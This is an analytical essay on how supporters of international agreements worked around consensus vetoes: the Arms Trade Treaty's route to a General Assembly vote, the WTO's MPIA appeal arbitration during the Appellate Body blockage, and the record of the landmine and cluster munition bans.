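The treaty's supporters accepted the condition to win US support, according to Reaching Critical Will (2012), a disarmament group that followed the talks. That support mattered because the United States was the world's largest arms exporter. The concession did not win over the other sceptical powers, and China, India, Pakistan and Russia again abstained.

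The 2009 resolution said the conference would work "on the basis of consensus", but Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament institute, wrote in Disarmament Insight's *Consensus rules the Arms Trade Treaty. Or does it?* (2009) that the phrase could still allow a vote as a last resort, as at the law of the sea conference. He thought that even a remote possibility of voting "concentrates the minds" and produces better compromises. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed American participation, warned that Washington could not ensure the conference would keep to consensus.

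The Arms Control Association's *Delegates Adopt ATT Rules of Procedure* describes the dispute over the negotiating rules, which governments settled in February 2012. Mexico, Norway and the Caribbean states wanted a vote whenever consensus failed, including on the treaty itself. Cuba claimed that even procedural decisions required consensus. Israel argued that the consensus rule was meant to prevent a vote from overriding states' vital security interests. The American position prevailed, so delegates could settle procedure by a two-thirds vote, but substance and the final text needed consensus.

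### The failure of July 2012

The four-week conference in New York lost almost two days to a dispute over the status of Palestine and the Holy See. Its president, the Argentine ambassador Roberto García Moritán, issued a full draft on 26 July, one day before the conference ended. Most diplomats expected to adopt it with minor changes.

Matthew Bolton, a political scientist who was in the room, describes the conference's last day in Global Policy's *Finding Beauty in the Ugly End to the Arms Trade Treaty Conference*. China refused to let regional organisations such as the European Union join the treaty unless the EU lifted its arms embargo on China by that evening. The American delegate then said that the United States needed more time to review the text, and Bolton heard "an audible gasp". Cuba, North Korea and Russia also asked for more time. In the afternoon Mexico read a statement from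 about 90 countries that had expected to adopt the treaty that day. The delegates agreed only on a report recording that they had not reached consensus.

The Americans had already won most of what they had asked for. Arms Control Association's *Next Steps for the Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) points out that their delegation had kept the text clear of its red lines, and that none of its remaining concerns were central. Paul Holtom, who studied arms transfers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued in The Global Observatory's *The UN Conference on an Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) that the coming presidential election explained the delay better than the draft did. The United States had demanded the consensus rule and had now used it to stop the treaty.

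### The fallback paragraph

The supporters could seek an Assembly vote on the July draft, try another round of talks, or leave the UN as the landmine negotiators had left the CCW. Holtom expected between half and three-quarters of UN members to vote for an amended draft. But the two largest exporters, the United States and Russia, wanted more talks. In *State Dept. on Outcome at Arms Trade Treaty Conference*, Nuland (2012) spoke for the American government, asking for a second round by consensus and opposing an Assembly vote on the current text.

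On 24 December 2012, the Assembly passed a follow-up resolution by 133 votes to none, with 17 abstentions. The resolution gave the Americans their second round of talks, and it gave the treaty's supporters a way out of those talks. It called a final conference for 18 to 28 March 2013, based on the July draft and under the same consensus rules.

The fallback is in paragraph 7 of the UN General Assembly's resolution *The arms trade treaty* (2013). The Assembly decided to "remain seized of the matter" during its current session, which means keeping the subject open for action. It also called on the conference president to report the outcome to an Assembly meeting as soon as possible after 28 March.

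The paragraph meant that if the conference failed the following March, supporters would have an open agenda item and a meeting within days. The July 2012 conference had no such follow-up mechanism, so when it failed, supporters had to wait until the autumn. The paragraph does not mention a vote or a blocked text, and it gave the Assembly no new power to adopt treaties. Peter Woolcott, the Australian ambassador who presided over the second conference, calls the arrangement "a built-in redundancy, an off-ramp" in *Arms Trade Treaty*, his history of the talks.

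Campaigners and sympathetic governments had worked to get the paragraph included. Anna McDonald, who led Oxfam's arms control campaign, recalls in Oxfam Australia's *Arms trade treaty may point a way forward for the U.N* that they had studied the precedents and thought the test ban was the best one. They also avoided a problem Australia had faced in 1996, when India could hold up the Conference's report. This time the Assembly had asked the president for a report, so a state would probably have gained little by blocking the conference's own report.

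### From three objections to a vote

On the afternoon of 28 March 2013, Woolcott announced that the conference was ready to adopt the treaty. Iran's representative raised a point of order and explained why his government could not join the consensus. North Korea and Syria followed. They complained, among other things, that the text favoured exporters over importers and ignored their proposals. Woolcott suspended the meeting for about an hour of consultations, then asked the three countries whether they really meant to prevent adoption. According to Amnesty UK's *Arms Trade Treaty blocked*, they very politely thanked him for asking and confirmed that they did.

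Mexico proposed adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no established definition of consensus and that nearly every state was ready to accept the text. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Japan and Nigeria supported the proposal. Syria's representative read out a legal opinion that consensus meant the absence of formal objections, and pointed out that he had just made one. According to ReliefWeb's *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty*, which reproduces the UN's press account, Russia called the Mexican proposal an "unacceptable manipulation". China and India also opposed the proposal.

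Woolcott ruled that there was no consensus. DIPublico notes that he did so only after Russia had spoken, and that he said he took Russia to be blocking. His later history names only Iran, North Korea and Syria as blocking. The ruling was sound whether or not Russia was blocking. A year earlier, Mexico had asked for rules that allowed voting and lost, so it could hardly claim that the rules already let a large majority prevail. Woolcott also had little reason to interpret the rules loosely when the Assembly could meet within days.

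Other governments disliked the text, but only these three blocked it. *The failure of consensus* (Acheson and Fihn, 2013), a report from the conference, lists Bolivia, Cuba, Indonesia and Venezuela as unwilling to support it, and Russia, India, Pakistan and the Arab Group among those with serious reservations. After the block, Britain's delegate called the evening "success deferred, not failure", and Kenya, on behalf of 11 other states including Britain, Mexico and the United States, proposed sending the treaty to the General Assembly.

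On 2 April the Assembly adopted Woolcott's final text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Iran, North Korea and Syria voted against, while China, India and Russia abstained. Unlike the test ban, the treaty needed only 50 ratifications, from any states, to take effect, and it did so in December 2014.

### What the fallback changed in the bargaining

In July 2012, a refusal to join the consensus left everyone without a treaty. When Iran, North Korea and Syria refused in March 2013, the president's last draft went to a vote in the General Assembly, so they could delay the treaty by five days but not stop it. The option of a vote also weakened the threat of blocking during the talks. When a sceptical government demanded a change, supporters could compare the weaker text with the one they would probably get through the Assembly.

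The option of a General Assembly vote took power from states that could only obstruct, but sceptics whose membership mattered kept a good deal of it because they could refuse to join. Supporters had good reason to make concessions to keep the United States, the largest exporter, and much less reason to make them for North Korea.

It also gave the United States a reason to settle. If the Americans had asked for more time in March, the others could have gone to the Assembly without them. Instead, the United States co-sponsored the resolution to adopt the treaty, though it had opposed a vote eight months earlier. McDonald suggests that it used the consensus process to get the text it wanted, then backed a vote to make sure the text passed. This suited the United States, which had shaped the treaty under a rule that gave it a veto, because Iran could not veto the result in the Assembly.

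The March text was stronger than the July draft, according to ICIP's *Lessons learned*, an account of the role of non-governmental groups. Woolcott says each of his three successive drafts was stronger than the one before. The fallback probably helped, but other things had changed too. The American election was over, and governments had had eight months to study the July draft.

Even with the fallback, Woolcott kept trying to win over the sceptics because he was still seeking consensus. Halfway through the March conference, Ghana spoke for more than 100 governments that wanted him to listen more to the majority.

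### What consensus had already cost

The supporters had made many of their concessions before the Assembly provided a fallback, and the March talks started from the July draft that contained them. The treaty covers small arms and the seven categories of major weapons, such as tanks and warships, in an existing UN register. Many states had wanted a broader list.

Ammunition was harder to agree on because the United States would not accept a duty to mark it or report transfers. The Global Observatory attributes this partly to the difficulty of tracking such large volumes and partly to fear of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. The final treaty requires parties to regulate ammunition exports and apply the same tests to them as to weapons exports, but Acheson and Fihn judge these provisions incomplete.

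Many African, Latin American and Caribbean states, and most of the sceptics, considered a ban on arming unauthorised non-state groups essential. The United States refused because it wanted to be free to arm people defending themselves against repressive governments. The treaty left out the ban as a concession to the United States, but this gave India, which was also reluctant, a reason to object. In March, India complained that the treaty's provisions on terrorism and non-state groups were weak.

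Other governments also influenced the text. India had sought protection for its defence contracts, and the final treaty bars parties from citing it as grounds for voiding defence cooperation agreements between them. China had objected to membership for regional organisations, and only states can join. Both countries abstained anyway. Governments may also leave commercially sensitive or national security information out of their reports, which weakens a treaty meant to make the arms trade more transparent.

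The treaty's central test for exports is a compromise. A party must refuse a sale if it finds an "overriding risk" of consequences such as serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The word "overriding" leaves the exporter considerable discretion, and Acheson and Fihn feared that without careful interpretation the treaty could legitimise irresponsible sales. But a firmer rule forbids any transfer if the exporting state knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

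The consensus rule only partly explains this. Under majority voting, the supporters might still have given way on ammunition to gain the United States, the largest exporter, but they could have weighed each concession against the membership it was likely to bring. Under consensus, they had to consider the demands of governments that might never join. Even the concessions to the United States achieved less than the supporters hoped, since it signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

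The negotiators included a way to amend the treaty. Its parties can consider amendments every three years, starting six years after the treaty took effect. They must first try for consensus, but if that fails, they can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote.

### The nuclear weapons ban: voting from the start

Supporters of the 2017 nuclear weapons ban shifted to the Assembly much earlier in the process, before there was a treaty text. They bypassed the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament by having the Assembly call a new conference under the Assembly's voting rules. They never had to offer the nuclear-armed states concessions to avoid a veto, and the treaty bans the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use.

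The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the talks, cast the single vote against the nuclear weapons ban, and Singapore abstained. Like the Arms Trade Treaty, the ban needed ratification by any 50 states to take effect. It did so in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

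## How do WTO members hear appeals while the Appellate Body is blocked?

After the United States stopped the Appellate Body from working, some WTO members made a side agreement on appeals, the MPIA. They stayed inside the WTO because the rules they wanted to enforce and the first stage of every case belonged to it. They wanted to keep a court they already had, unlike the coalitions that banned landmines and cluster munitions, which wanted a new rule.

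### From a complaint to a binding ruling

A government that thinks another has broken WTO rules first asks it for consultations. If these fail, it can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every WTO member sits, to set up a panel for that one dispute. The accused government can block the first request but not the second. The panel then reports on whether that government has broken the rules. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people, three of whom heard each case.

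The final report became binding only once the Dispute Settlement Body adopted it. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, adoption required consensus, so a losing government could veto the ruling against it. The WTO replaced this rule with "reverse consensus", under which members adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025, *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*). Governments lost their veto over rulings but could still block the appointment of Appellate Body judges, who served four-year terms, because appointments still needed ordinary consensus.

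### How the United States emptied the Appellate Body

The United States used this veto under presidents of both parties. Okim and Akpamgbo trace the dispute back to 2011, when the Obama administration refused to reappoint Jennifer Hillman. In 2016 the same administration blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean who had sat on many cases that the United States lost. The Trump administration blocked all new appointments from 2017, and the Biden administration continued the policy. As terms ran out, the body fell to one member in December 2019, when it needed three to hear an appeal. That member's term ended a year later.

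*Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a review by Japan's trade ministry (METI), sets out the American objections. The United States complained that the Appellate Body ignored its 90-day deadline and let members whose terms had ended finish their cases. It also objected that the body gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer to resolve a dispute, reviewed countries' domestic laws, and treated its own earlier rulings as precedent. The broader complaint was that the judges had created obligations no government had agreed to. American officials especially disliked rulings against "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties that leaves out the sales that would lower them. They also objected to rulings on when a state-owned company counts as a "public body" under the subsidy rules, which they thought favoured countries like China.

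The complaint about delay was fair. The last 20 appeals took 360 days on average (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*), and the Appellate Body last met its 90-day deadline in July 2014. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, proposed a decision to address the main complaints, including the missed deadline, precedent and overreach, and a great majority of members supported it. The United States refused because nobody had discussed why the Appellate Body had departed from its rules or how to make it follow them. This objection had some merit, since the judges had missed a deadline that was already in the rules.

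Members have since repeatedly proposed to start filling the seats. Colombia presented the 102nd such proposal on 24 November 2026 on behalf of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States again refused, saying it had identified 56 examples of the Appellate Body exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019. It also rejected the argument that the body should operate fully while members discussed reform.

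### Appeals into the void

Once a government appeals a panel's report, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt the report until the appeal is over. Nobody can hear the appeal while the Appellate Body is blocked, so the report does not become binding, and the winner cannot ask the WTO to authorise retaliation if the loser ignores it. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void", and it gives the losing government back the veto over panel reports that it had under the GATT.

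METI counts 26 cases that governments had appealed "into the void", to the blocked Appellate Body, by the end of March 2025. The parties later resolved two, and the other 24 remained suspended, along with seven older appeals that the Appellate Body had not finished. Members also started fewer disputes, with requests for consultations falling from 105 in 2015–2019 to 38 in 2020–2024, though the loss of appeals may not be the only reason. Between the same periods, the number of disputes that ended in a settlement, withdrawal or something similar rose from 11 to 20. Losing governments did not always appeal, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopted panel reports in 13 disputes in 2020–2024.

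The United States has itself appealed to the body it blocks. On 30 January 2026 a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about American tax credits that paid a bonus for domestic content. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed in February, the same month it blocked, for the 95th time, the proposal to fill the body's seats. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), a note for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, concludes that members who demand stricter subsidy rules for others can break the existing ones without meaningful consequence.

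The European Union, the MPIA's main sponsor, has also appealed to the empty Appellate Body. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on stainless steel from Indonesia. The EU repeatedly asked Indonesia to use the MPIA in the dispute, but Indonesia declined. In November each side appealed parts of the ruling to the Appellate Body.

Some governments have prepared to retaliate without the WTO's authorisation. According to WTO Plurilaterals, a website that tracks agreements among groups of WTO members, Brazil announced a measure that would let it retaliate once it had won before a panel and the loser had appealed to the blocked Appellate Body. Brazil was following the EU, which had taken a similar step in February 2021.

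### How the MPIA replaces an appeal

Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. They have to notify the other members but do not need their consent. The United States could therefore keep the Appellate Body empty but could not stop other members from arbitrating. Members of a joint AI lab would have a similar option only if its founders had written one into the rules. In March 2020, ministers from the EU and 15 other WTO members announced that they would use Article 25 for appeals. The European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020) records that they and several members that joined later notified the WTO of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) on 30 April, and that it took effect that day.

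Governments that join the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) promise to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with each other, instead of appealing to the blocked Appellate Body. METI calls this a "gentlemen's agreement" because the promise is only political. The legal duty comes from a separate agreement that the two governments make in each dispute, within 60 days after the WTO establishes the panel. Okim and Akpamgbo see a weakness here, because a government could judge its chances in a particular case and then refuse to make that agreement. But Pauwelyn found that, up to mid-2023, participants had made it on time in all eight of their disputes that had reached a panel.

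The EU and Colombia, both founding participants in the MPIA, agreed on their appeal procedure in July 2020 for a dispute over Colombian anti-dumping duties on frozen fries. The panel then worked as usual, with two rounds of written submissions and two hearings, and gave its final report to the two parties. Normally, the panel would next circulate the report to all WTO members, and the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body. Under the MPIA, either party can stop the case before that stage by asking the panel to suspend its work no later than ten days before circulation, and the panel must agree. Either party then has 20 days to file a notice of appeal with its full written argument, and the other has five more days to file its own appeal.

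The participants keep a pool of ten arbitrators, and a random draw picks three for each appeal. An arbitrator may come from one of the countries in the dispute, but two nationals of the same member may not sit on the same case. The participants chose the first pool by consensus, so in principle a single participant could block the choice of arbitrators, as the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. They did, however, agree to replace part of the pool in May 2025.

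The arbitrators have 90 days from the notice of appeal to issue their award. The other side must respond by day 18, and the hearing takes place between days 30 and 45. To keep to the timetable, the arbitrators can limit the length of documents and hearings. They can also suggest that the parties drop claims that the panel assessed the facts badly, which used to slow the Appellate Body down. They may decide only questions that the parties have raised and that are necessary to resolve the dispute. These rules address American complaints about delay and unnecessary opinions, although the United States has not joined the arrangement.

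The arbitration award binds the two governments as soon as they receive it, because under Article 25 they have agreed in advance to abide by it. They notify it to the Dispute Settlement Body, where any member may comment, but the members do not vote on or adopt it. The WTO's usual rules on compliance and retaliation then apply. Okim and Akpamgbo object that members lose the chance to jointly reject a bad ruling. The loss seems small, since under reverse consensus they could reject a ruling only if every member, including the winner, agreed.

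The MPIA still depends on the WTO, which pays the arbitrators from its ordinary budget and provides secretariat staff to assist them. To keep these staff independent, the WTO chooses them from divisions that do not normally advise panels, and they answer only to the arbitrators on the substance of the case.

### Fries, patents and the cases that never reached an appeal

The first appeal by this method involved Türkiye, which was not a member of the MPIA. Türkiye and the EU agreed to use the MPIA's procedures for a dispute about pharmaceuticals. Türkiye appealed in April 2022, and the arbitrators issued their award on 25 July. A government can therefore use the method for a single dispute without joining the MPIA, if its opponent agrees.

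The fries case produced the first award under the MPIA itself, on 21 December 2022. The arbitrators took 74 days. They reversed one of the panel's findings against Colombia and upheld the three others under appeal. Colombia disagreed with parts of the award but said it intended to comply, and praised the MPIA as a workable temporary replacement. The award was 39 pages, while the Appellate Body's last ten reports had averaged 112.

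The arbitrators also deferred more to Colombia, the government under challenge, than the panel had. Anti-dumping law allows more than one "permissible" interpretation of its rules, so the arbitrators asked whether someone applying the normal rules of treaty interpretation could have reached Colombia's reading, even if they would have reached a different one themselves. This approach leaves governments more room to impose duties, which is roughly what American critics of the Appellate Body had wanted.

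The second award, on 21 July 2025, reversed the EU's earlier loss in a dispute with China over standard-essential patents. These patents cover technology that manufacturers, such as phone makers, must use to comply with a technical standard. In August 2020 China's Supreme People's Court held that Chinese courts could forbid a patent holder to enforce its patents in foreign courts. Anyone who disobeyed such an "anti-suit injunction" faced a fine of one million yuan a day, according to the National Law Review's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025). The EU complained that the injunctions stopped its companies from using their patent rights in other countries.

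The panel rejected the EU's main argument, but the arbitrators accepted it. They held that TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, implies a duty not to frustrate the protection of patents in other members' territory, and that China's policy broke the agreement. In *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance*, another paper for the South Centre, Syam (2026) sees this as overreach and fears that governments could use the new duty to challenge legitimate public-interest measures because of their effects on patents abroad. The award may still be right in law, but the United States had long made much the same criticism of the Appellate Body.

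Most disputes between MPIA participants ended without an appeal. There were two awards in five years, compared with 26 appeals into the void. By the end of March 2025, METI counted 13 cases in which the parties had agreed to use the MPIA or its procedures. Five ended in a settlement or something similar, four ended with the Dispute Settlement Body adopting the panel report, two were still before panels, and the other two were the fries and pharmaceuticals cases. None had been appealed into the void. Australia and Canada, for example, settled a dispute over wine, and Costa Rica accepted a ruling for Mexico on avocados. Pauwelyn thinks the promise not to appeal into the void may have helped in both. He is one of the MPIA's arbitrators, but the argument is plausible, because a government that can't escape a ruling has more reason to settle or comply.

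A study by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, summarised by WTO Plurilaterals, found that MPIA participants have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. The MPIA may not be the only reason, because governments that volunteer for binding appeals are probably already more inclined to respect rulings.

### Who has joined, and what the trade figure covers

The MPIA had 62 members when Cambodia joined in September 2026, and together they accounted for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to European Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That count includes the EU and each of its 27 states, which are separate WTO members. If the EU and its states count as one, the MPIA has grown from 27 participants in March 2025 to 35. The newcomers include Britain, Malaysia, Paraguay and Viet Nam.

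The trade figure probably overstates how much the MPIA protects. It appears to be the members' share of all trade, including trade with outsiders, but the MPIA applies only when both sides of a dispute have joined. The United States, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Türkiye have not joined. *The UK Joins the MPIA*, a blog post from June 2025, suggests that a government may stay out so that it can still appeal into the void when it is defending a case, although it would rather rule out such appeals when it is bringing one.

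The MPIA doesn't help its participants in disputes with governments that haven't joined it, such as the United States. In November 2026 Brazil, a founding participant, asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 per cent and 12.5 per cent on its products. The United States refused the first request, as it was entitled to do. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can't hear the case.

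### Why investment facilitation can be blocked and the MPIA cannot

The MPIA's founders needed nobody else's permission because the WTO's rules already allowed arbitration. Members who want new rules among themselves have less freedom. Many members support an Investment Facilitation Agreement, which aims to make it easier for foreign investors to find information and obtain permits. It would bind only the members that join, but adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires a consensus of the whole membership, so even a government that doesn't want to join can keep it out. Its supporters could still apply it as a separate treaty, but without the WTO's legal framework.

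Governments are inconsistent about these side agreements. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the African, Caribbean and Pacific group says nothing positive about them in the debate on WTO reform, yet two-thirds of its members are in the investment agreement. Brazil uses the MPIA, but in July 2026 it joined India, Pakistan and the United States in questioning the WTO status of an e-commerce deal among 67 members. China and Singapore defended the deal's interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). For a group that wants to go ahead inside an organisation, whether existing rules already permit its agreement seems to matter more than general support for side agreements.

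### Does the MPIA take the pressure off?

India argues that a club of willing members undermines consensus in the WTO, and that pressure on the United States will fade if the MPIA works well enough for its members. Lari-Williams (2026) reports this criticism in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* and finds some support for it in the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 29 March 2026.

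WTO reform was the main subject in Yaoundé, but the dispute system hardly featured. The EU had called for a fully working system open to all members, yet its proposed programme of work mentioned dispute reform only in a footnote, which put off the talks until conditions were right. The chair of the Dispute Settlement Body reported that members supported resuming work "once the time is right and members are ready". In *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a statement issued on 28 March, the MPIA's ministers called reform their "priority objective" and invited others to join the MPIA in the meantime. They also welcomed Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova, which had joined in the preceding weeks.

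There has been a little movement since. *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (Kanth, 2026) reported hopes that the Dispute Settlement Body's new Brazilian chair would revive the talks. By October members were holding information sessions on dispute reform, including one on making panel reports final. But that month's formal reform discussions covered decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field rather than dispute reform, according to the WTO's *Members intensify discussions on WTO reform* (2026).

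The order of events counts against India's charge where the United States is concerned. The Americans started blocking appointments years before the MPIA existed, and they rejected Walker's proposal when doing so meant that nobody would have an appeal. There is little reason to think they would have given way later if the EU, China and Japan had also been stuck without appeals. The lack of a working Appellate Body mostly hurts governments that win cases, and it has spared the United States from complying with rulings like the one on its tax credits.

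India has a better case about the MPIA's own members. The arrangement improves their outside option (what they can get without the blocked body), so they have less need to accept American terms. In 2024 WTO members spent about 170 hours on reform of the dispute system. Most wanted to keep the main features of the old appeal system, but members remained far apart on whether the appeal body should be permanent and whether every losing party should have an automatic right to appeal. A government that already has binding appeals with most of its trading partners is under less pressure to compromise on these questions.

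Whether holding out is bad depends on the reform on offer. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) conclude that many of the proposals in those talks would weaken appeals, and they hope the MPIA will expand to cover every WTO member. Van den Bossche once chaired the Appellate Body, so he has reason to favour a similar system. But the critics would have to show that WTO members would have reached a better settlement if the MPIA had never been created, and the failure of talks in 2019, before it existed, suggests that they wouldn't have. In the meantime, the MPIA's members would have had no binding appeals in disputes with one another.

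Simon Lester, who writes on trade law, suggests using the MPIA to bring the United States back. If it worked well for several years and more holdouts joined, members could offer a future American administration a version of it in place of the Appellate Body. Britain, one of the holdouts he named, has since joined. But the United States says the MPIA repeats the judicial overreach it rejected in the Appellate Body, and it can now cite the award against China as a new example.

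## Do these agreements work without the states that stayed out?

A government that stays out of the MPIA cannot interfere with an appeal between two members. Weapons treaties are harder to make work without every state, because mines laid by non-members still kill people. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions could work by getting members to give up the weapons, and perhaps also by restraining governments that never joined. Members have mostly kept their promises, at least until war came close. The effect on non-members is much weaker and easier to reverse.

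### What the members gave up

Most of the evidence comes from campaigners. ICBL-CMC, formed by the merger of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, publishes an annual report on each treaty. It gathers public information, carries out no inspections and keeps its researchers out of war zones, so it surely misses some use of the weapons and many casualties. It wants the bans to succeed, but it describes member states' failures in detail.

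The parties have destroyed stockpiles and cleared mined land without Russia or the United States joining. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 94 parties have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Only Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks past their deadlines, which were 2008 and 2010 respectively. Clearing mines from the ground has gone more slowly. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing by 2025, and only five have finished since. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, a charity that does much of this work.

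The cluster munition convention has an even better record on use. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of the weapons by any of the convention's 112 parties since governments adopted the text in May 2008.

The landmine treaty's compliance record is no longer as good. There are growing signs that Ukraine, a party to it, has used anti-personnel mines since 2022. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another party, of laying new mines along their disputed border, where several Thai soldiers on patrol had lost limbs. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its own side. A British mine expert who studied photographs of the mines thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Thailand used the treaty's procedure for seeking an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia answered in October,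 by which time the two armies had fought for four days.

### Casualties, and what they measure

Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, up from 6,279 in 2024 and the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines, but the country figures suggest other causes too. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, which together make up half the total. Neither country is a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. Myanmar's figure fell slightly from 2024, while Syria's rose by more than half, mainly because people were returning to mined land after the Assad government fell.

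Casualty totals are a poor measure of whether members obey the treaty. Old mines keep killing people after a government joins, and 36 of the 52 countries and areas with casualties in 2024 were parties. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make, caused 2,077 of that year's casualties, more than any other type of device. Casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, which are closer to what the negotiators had in mind, tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. Myanmar's army and Russia, both outside the treaty, used mines extensively in those years.

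Cluster munition casualties depend even more on a few states. They rose from 314 in 2024 (Particle News, *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*) to at least 1,063 in 2025. Mines Action Canada (2026) attributes 946 of the 2025 casualties to attacks and 117 to remnants. It places 927 of them, nearly nine-tenths, in Ukraine, and neither side in the war there has joined the convention.

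### Why the Arms Trade Treaty is harder to judge

It is easier to tell whether a government has destroyed its landmines than whether it has complied with the Arms Trade Treaty, because the treaty's "overriding risk" test is more open to argument. Governments may also leave sensitive sales out of their reports, so even a complete set of reports would show only part of the trade.

Trade totals also would not show whether the treaty works. Even if it worked perfectly, exporters might sell as many weapons as before, but to different buyers. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to know which sales a government would have approved without it. Refused sales would be better evidence, especially if refusing cost the exporter money and a similar exporter outside the treaty took the order.

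The treaty does not cover some of the transfers that matter most. North Korea appears to have supplied Russia with cluster munitions, and neither country has joined. The United States has not ratified the treaty either. These transfers do not violate the treaty, but they limit what it can achieve even if every member applies it carefully.

### Stigma, money and allies

Supporters of the two weapon bans expect more than stigma to restrain the states that reject them. Banks may stop financing a banned weapon and manufacturers may stop making it because the business has become shameful, which makes the weapon harder to buy. Allies that have joined the ban may refuse to help with the weapon's use, which gives a government that wants to fight alongside them a reason not to bring it.

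UN General Assembly votes give this argument some support. Every year the Assembly votes on a resolution urging all states to join the landmine ban. It passed by 142 votes to none in 1997, with 18 abstentions, and by 173 to 1 in 2024, with 14 abstentions. More than a dozen governments joined the treaty after voting for several of these resolutions. Even some states that abstain, including India, Pakistan and South Korea, say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but that security needs keep them out.

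The list of abstainers, however, has hardly changed. ICBL-CMC lists 13 non-parties that have withheld their support since 1997, including the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. In 2024 Russia went further and cast the only vote against. The norm has spread mostly among governments that were willing to accept it. Egypt and Iran still complain that the negotiators worked outside the UN, though it is doubtful that either would have joined a treaty negotiated within it.

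The financial effect looks reversible. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped production. In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026). Stigma may have helped to end production, but an order from a large customer was enough to restart it. Human Rights Watch lists evidence of recent production in eight other countries, including China, India, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea.

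### American landmine policy

The United States is a good test of whether the landmine treaty influences states outside it, because successive presidents have moved closer to the treaty and then away from it. In June 2014 Barack Obama's administration announced that it would stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines and would no longer use them outside the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump's administration allowed production and wider use again in January 2020. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* describes both decisions.

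Joe Biden called the 2020 policy "reckless" and restored the limits in 2022. He also barred exports and promised "diligent efforts" to find solutions that would let the United States eventually join the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. But on 20 November 2024 his administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. The transfers violated the administration's own policy and, it seems, an American halt on exports dating from 1992. The treaty also forbade Ukraine to accept the mines.

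A year later, on 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo withdrawing the 2022 limits. He called mines a "force multiplier" and asked for a new policy within 90 days that would lift the geographic restrictions, according to *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald.

Under Obama and Biden, the United States had in effect adopted the treaty's rules with the Korean exception that other delegations refused in Oslo. That choice, especially the promise to work towards joining, is hard to explain without the treaty. But neither president bound his successor to the limits, and Biden made an exception as soon as a partner urgently wanted the mines.

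The Pentagon's interim rules still require mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves, because the United States is a party to the amended CCW protocol. Defenders of consensus can fairly cite this, since the weaker treaty that the United States joined still restricts its armed forces even though it has dropped its policy of following most of the stronger one.

### The war in Ukraine

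The United States did not scrap nearly all its cluster munitions by 2018, although Article 36 had expected it to. Particle News reports that it sent them to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024. Human Rights Watch says the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send more. Handicap International reports that the State Department notified Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

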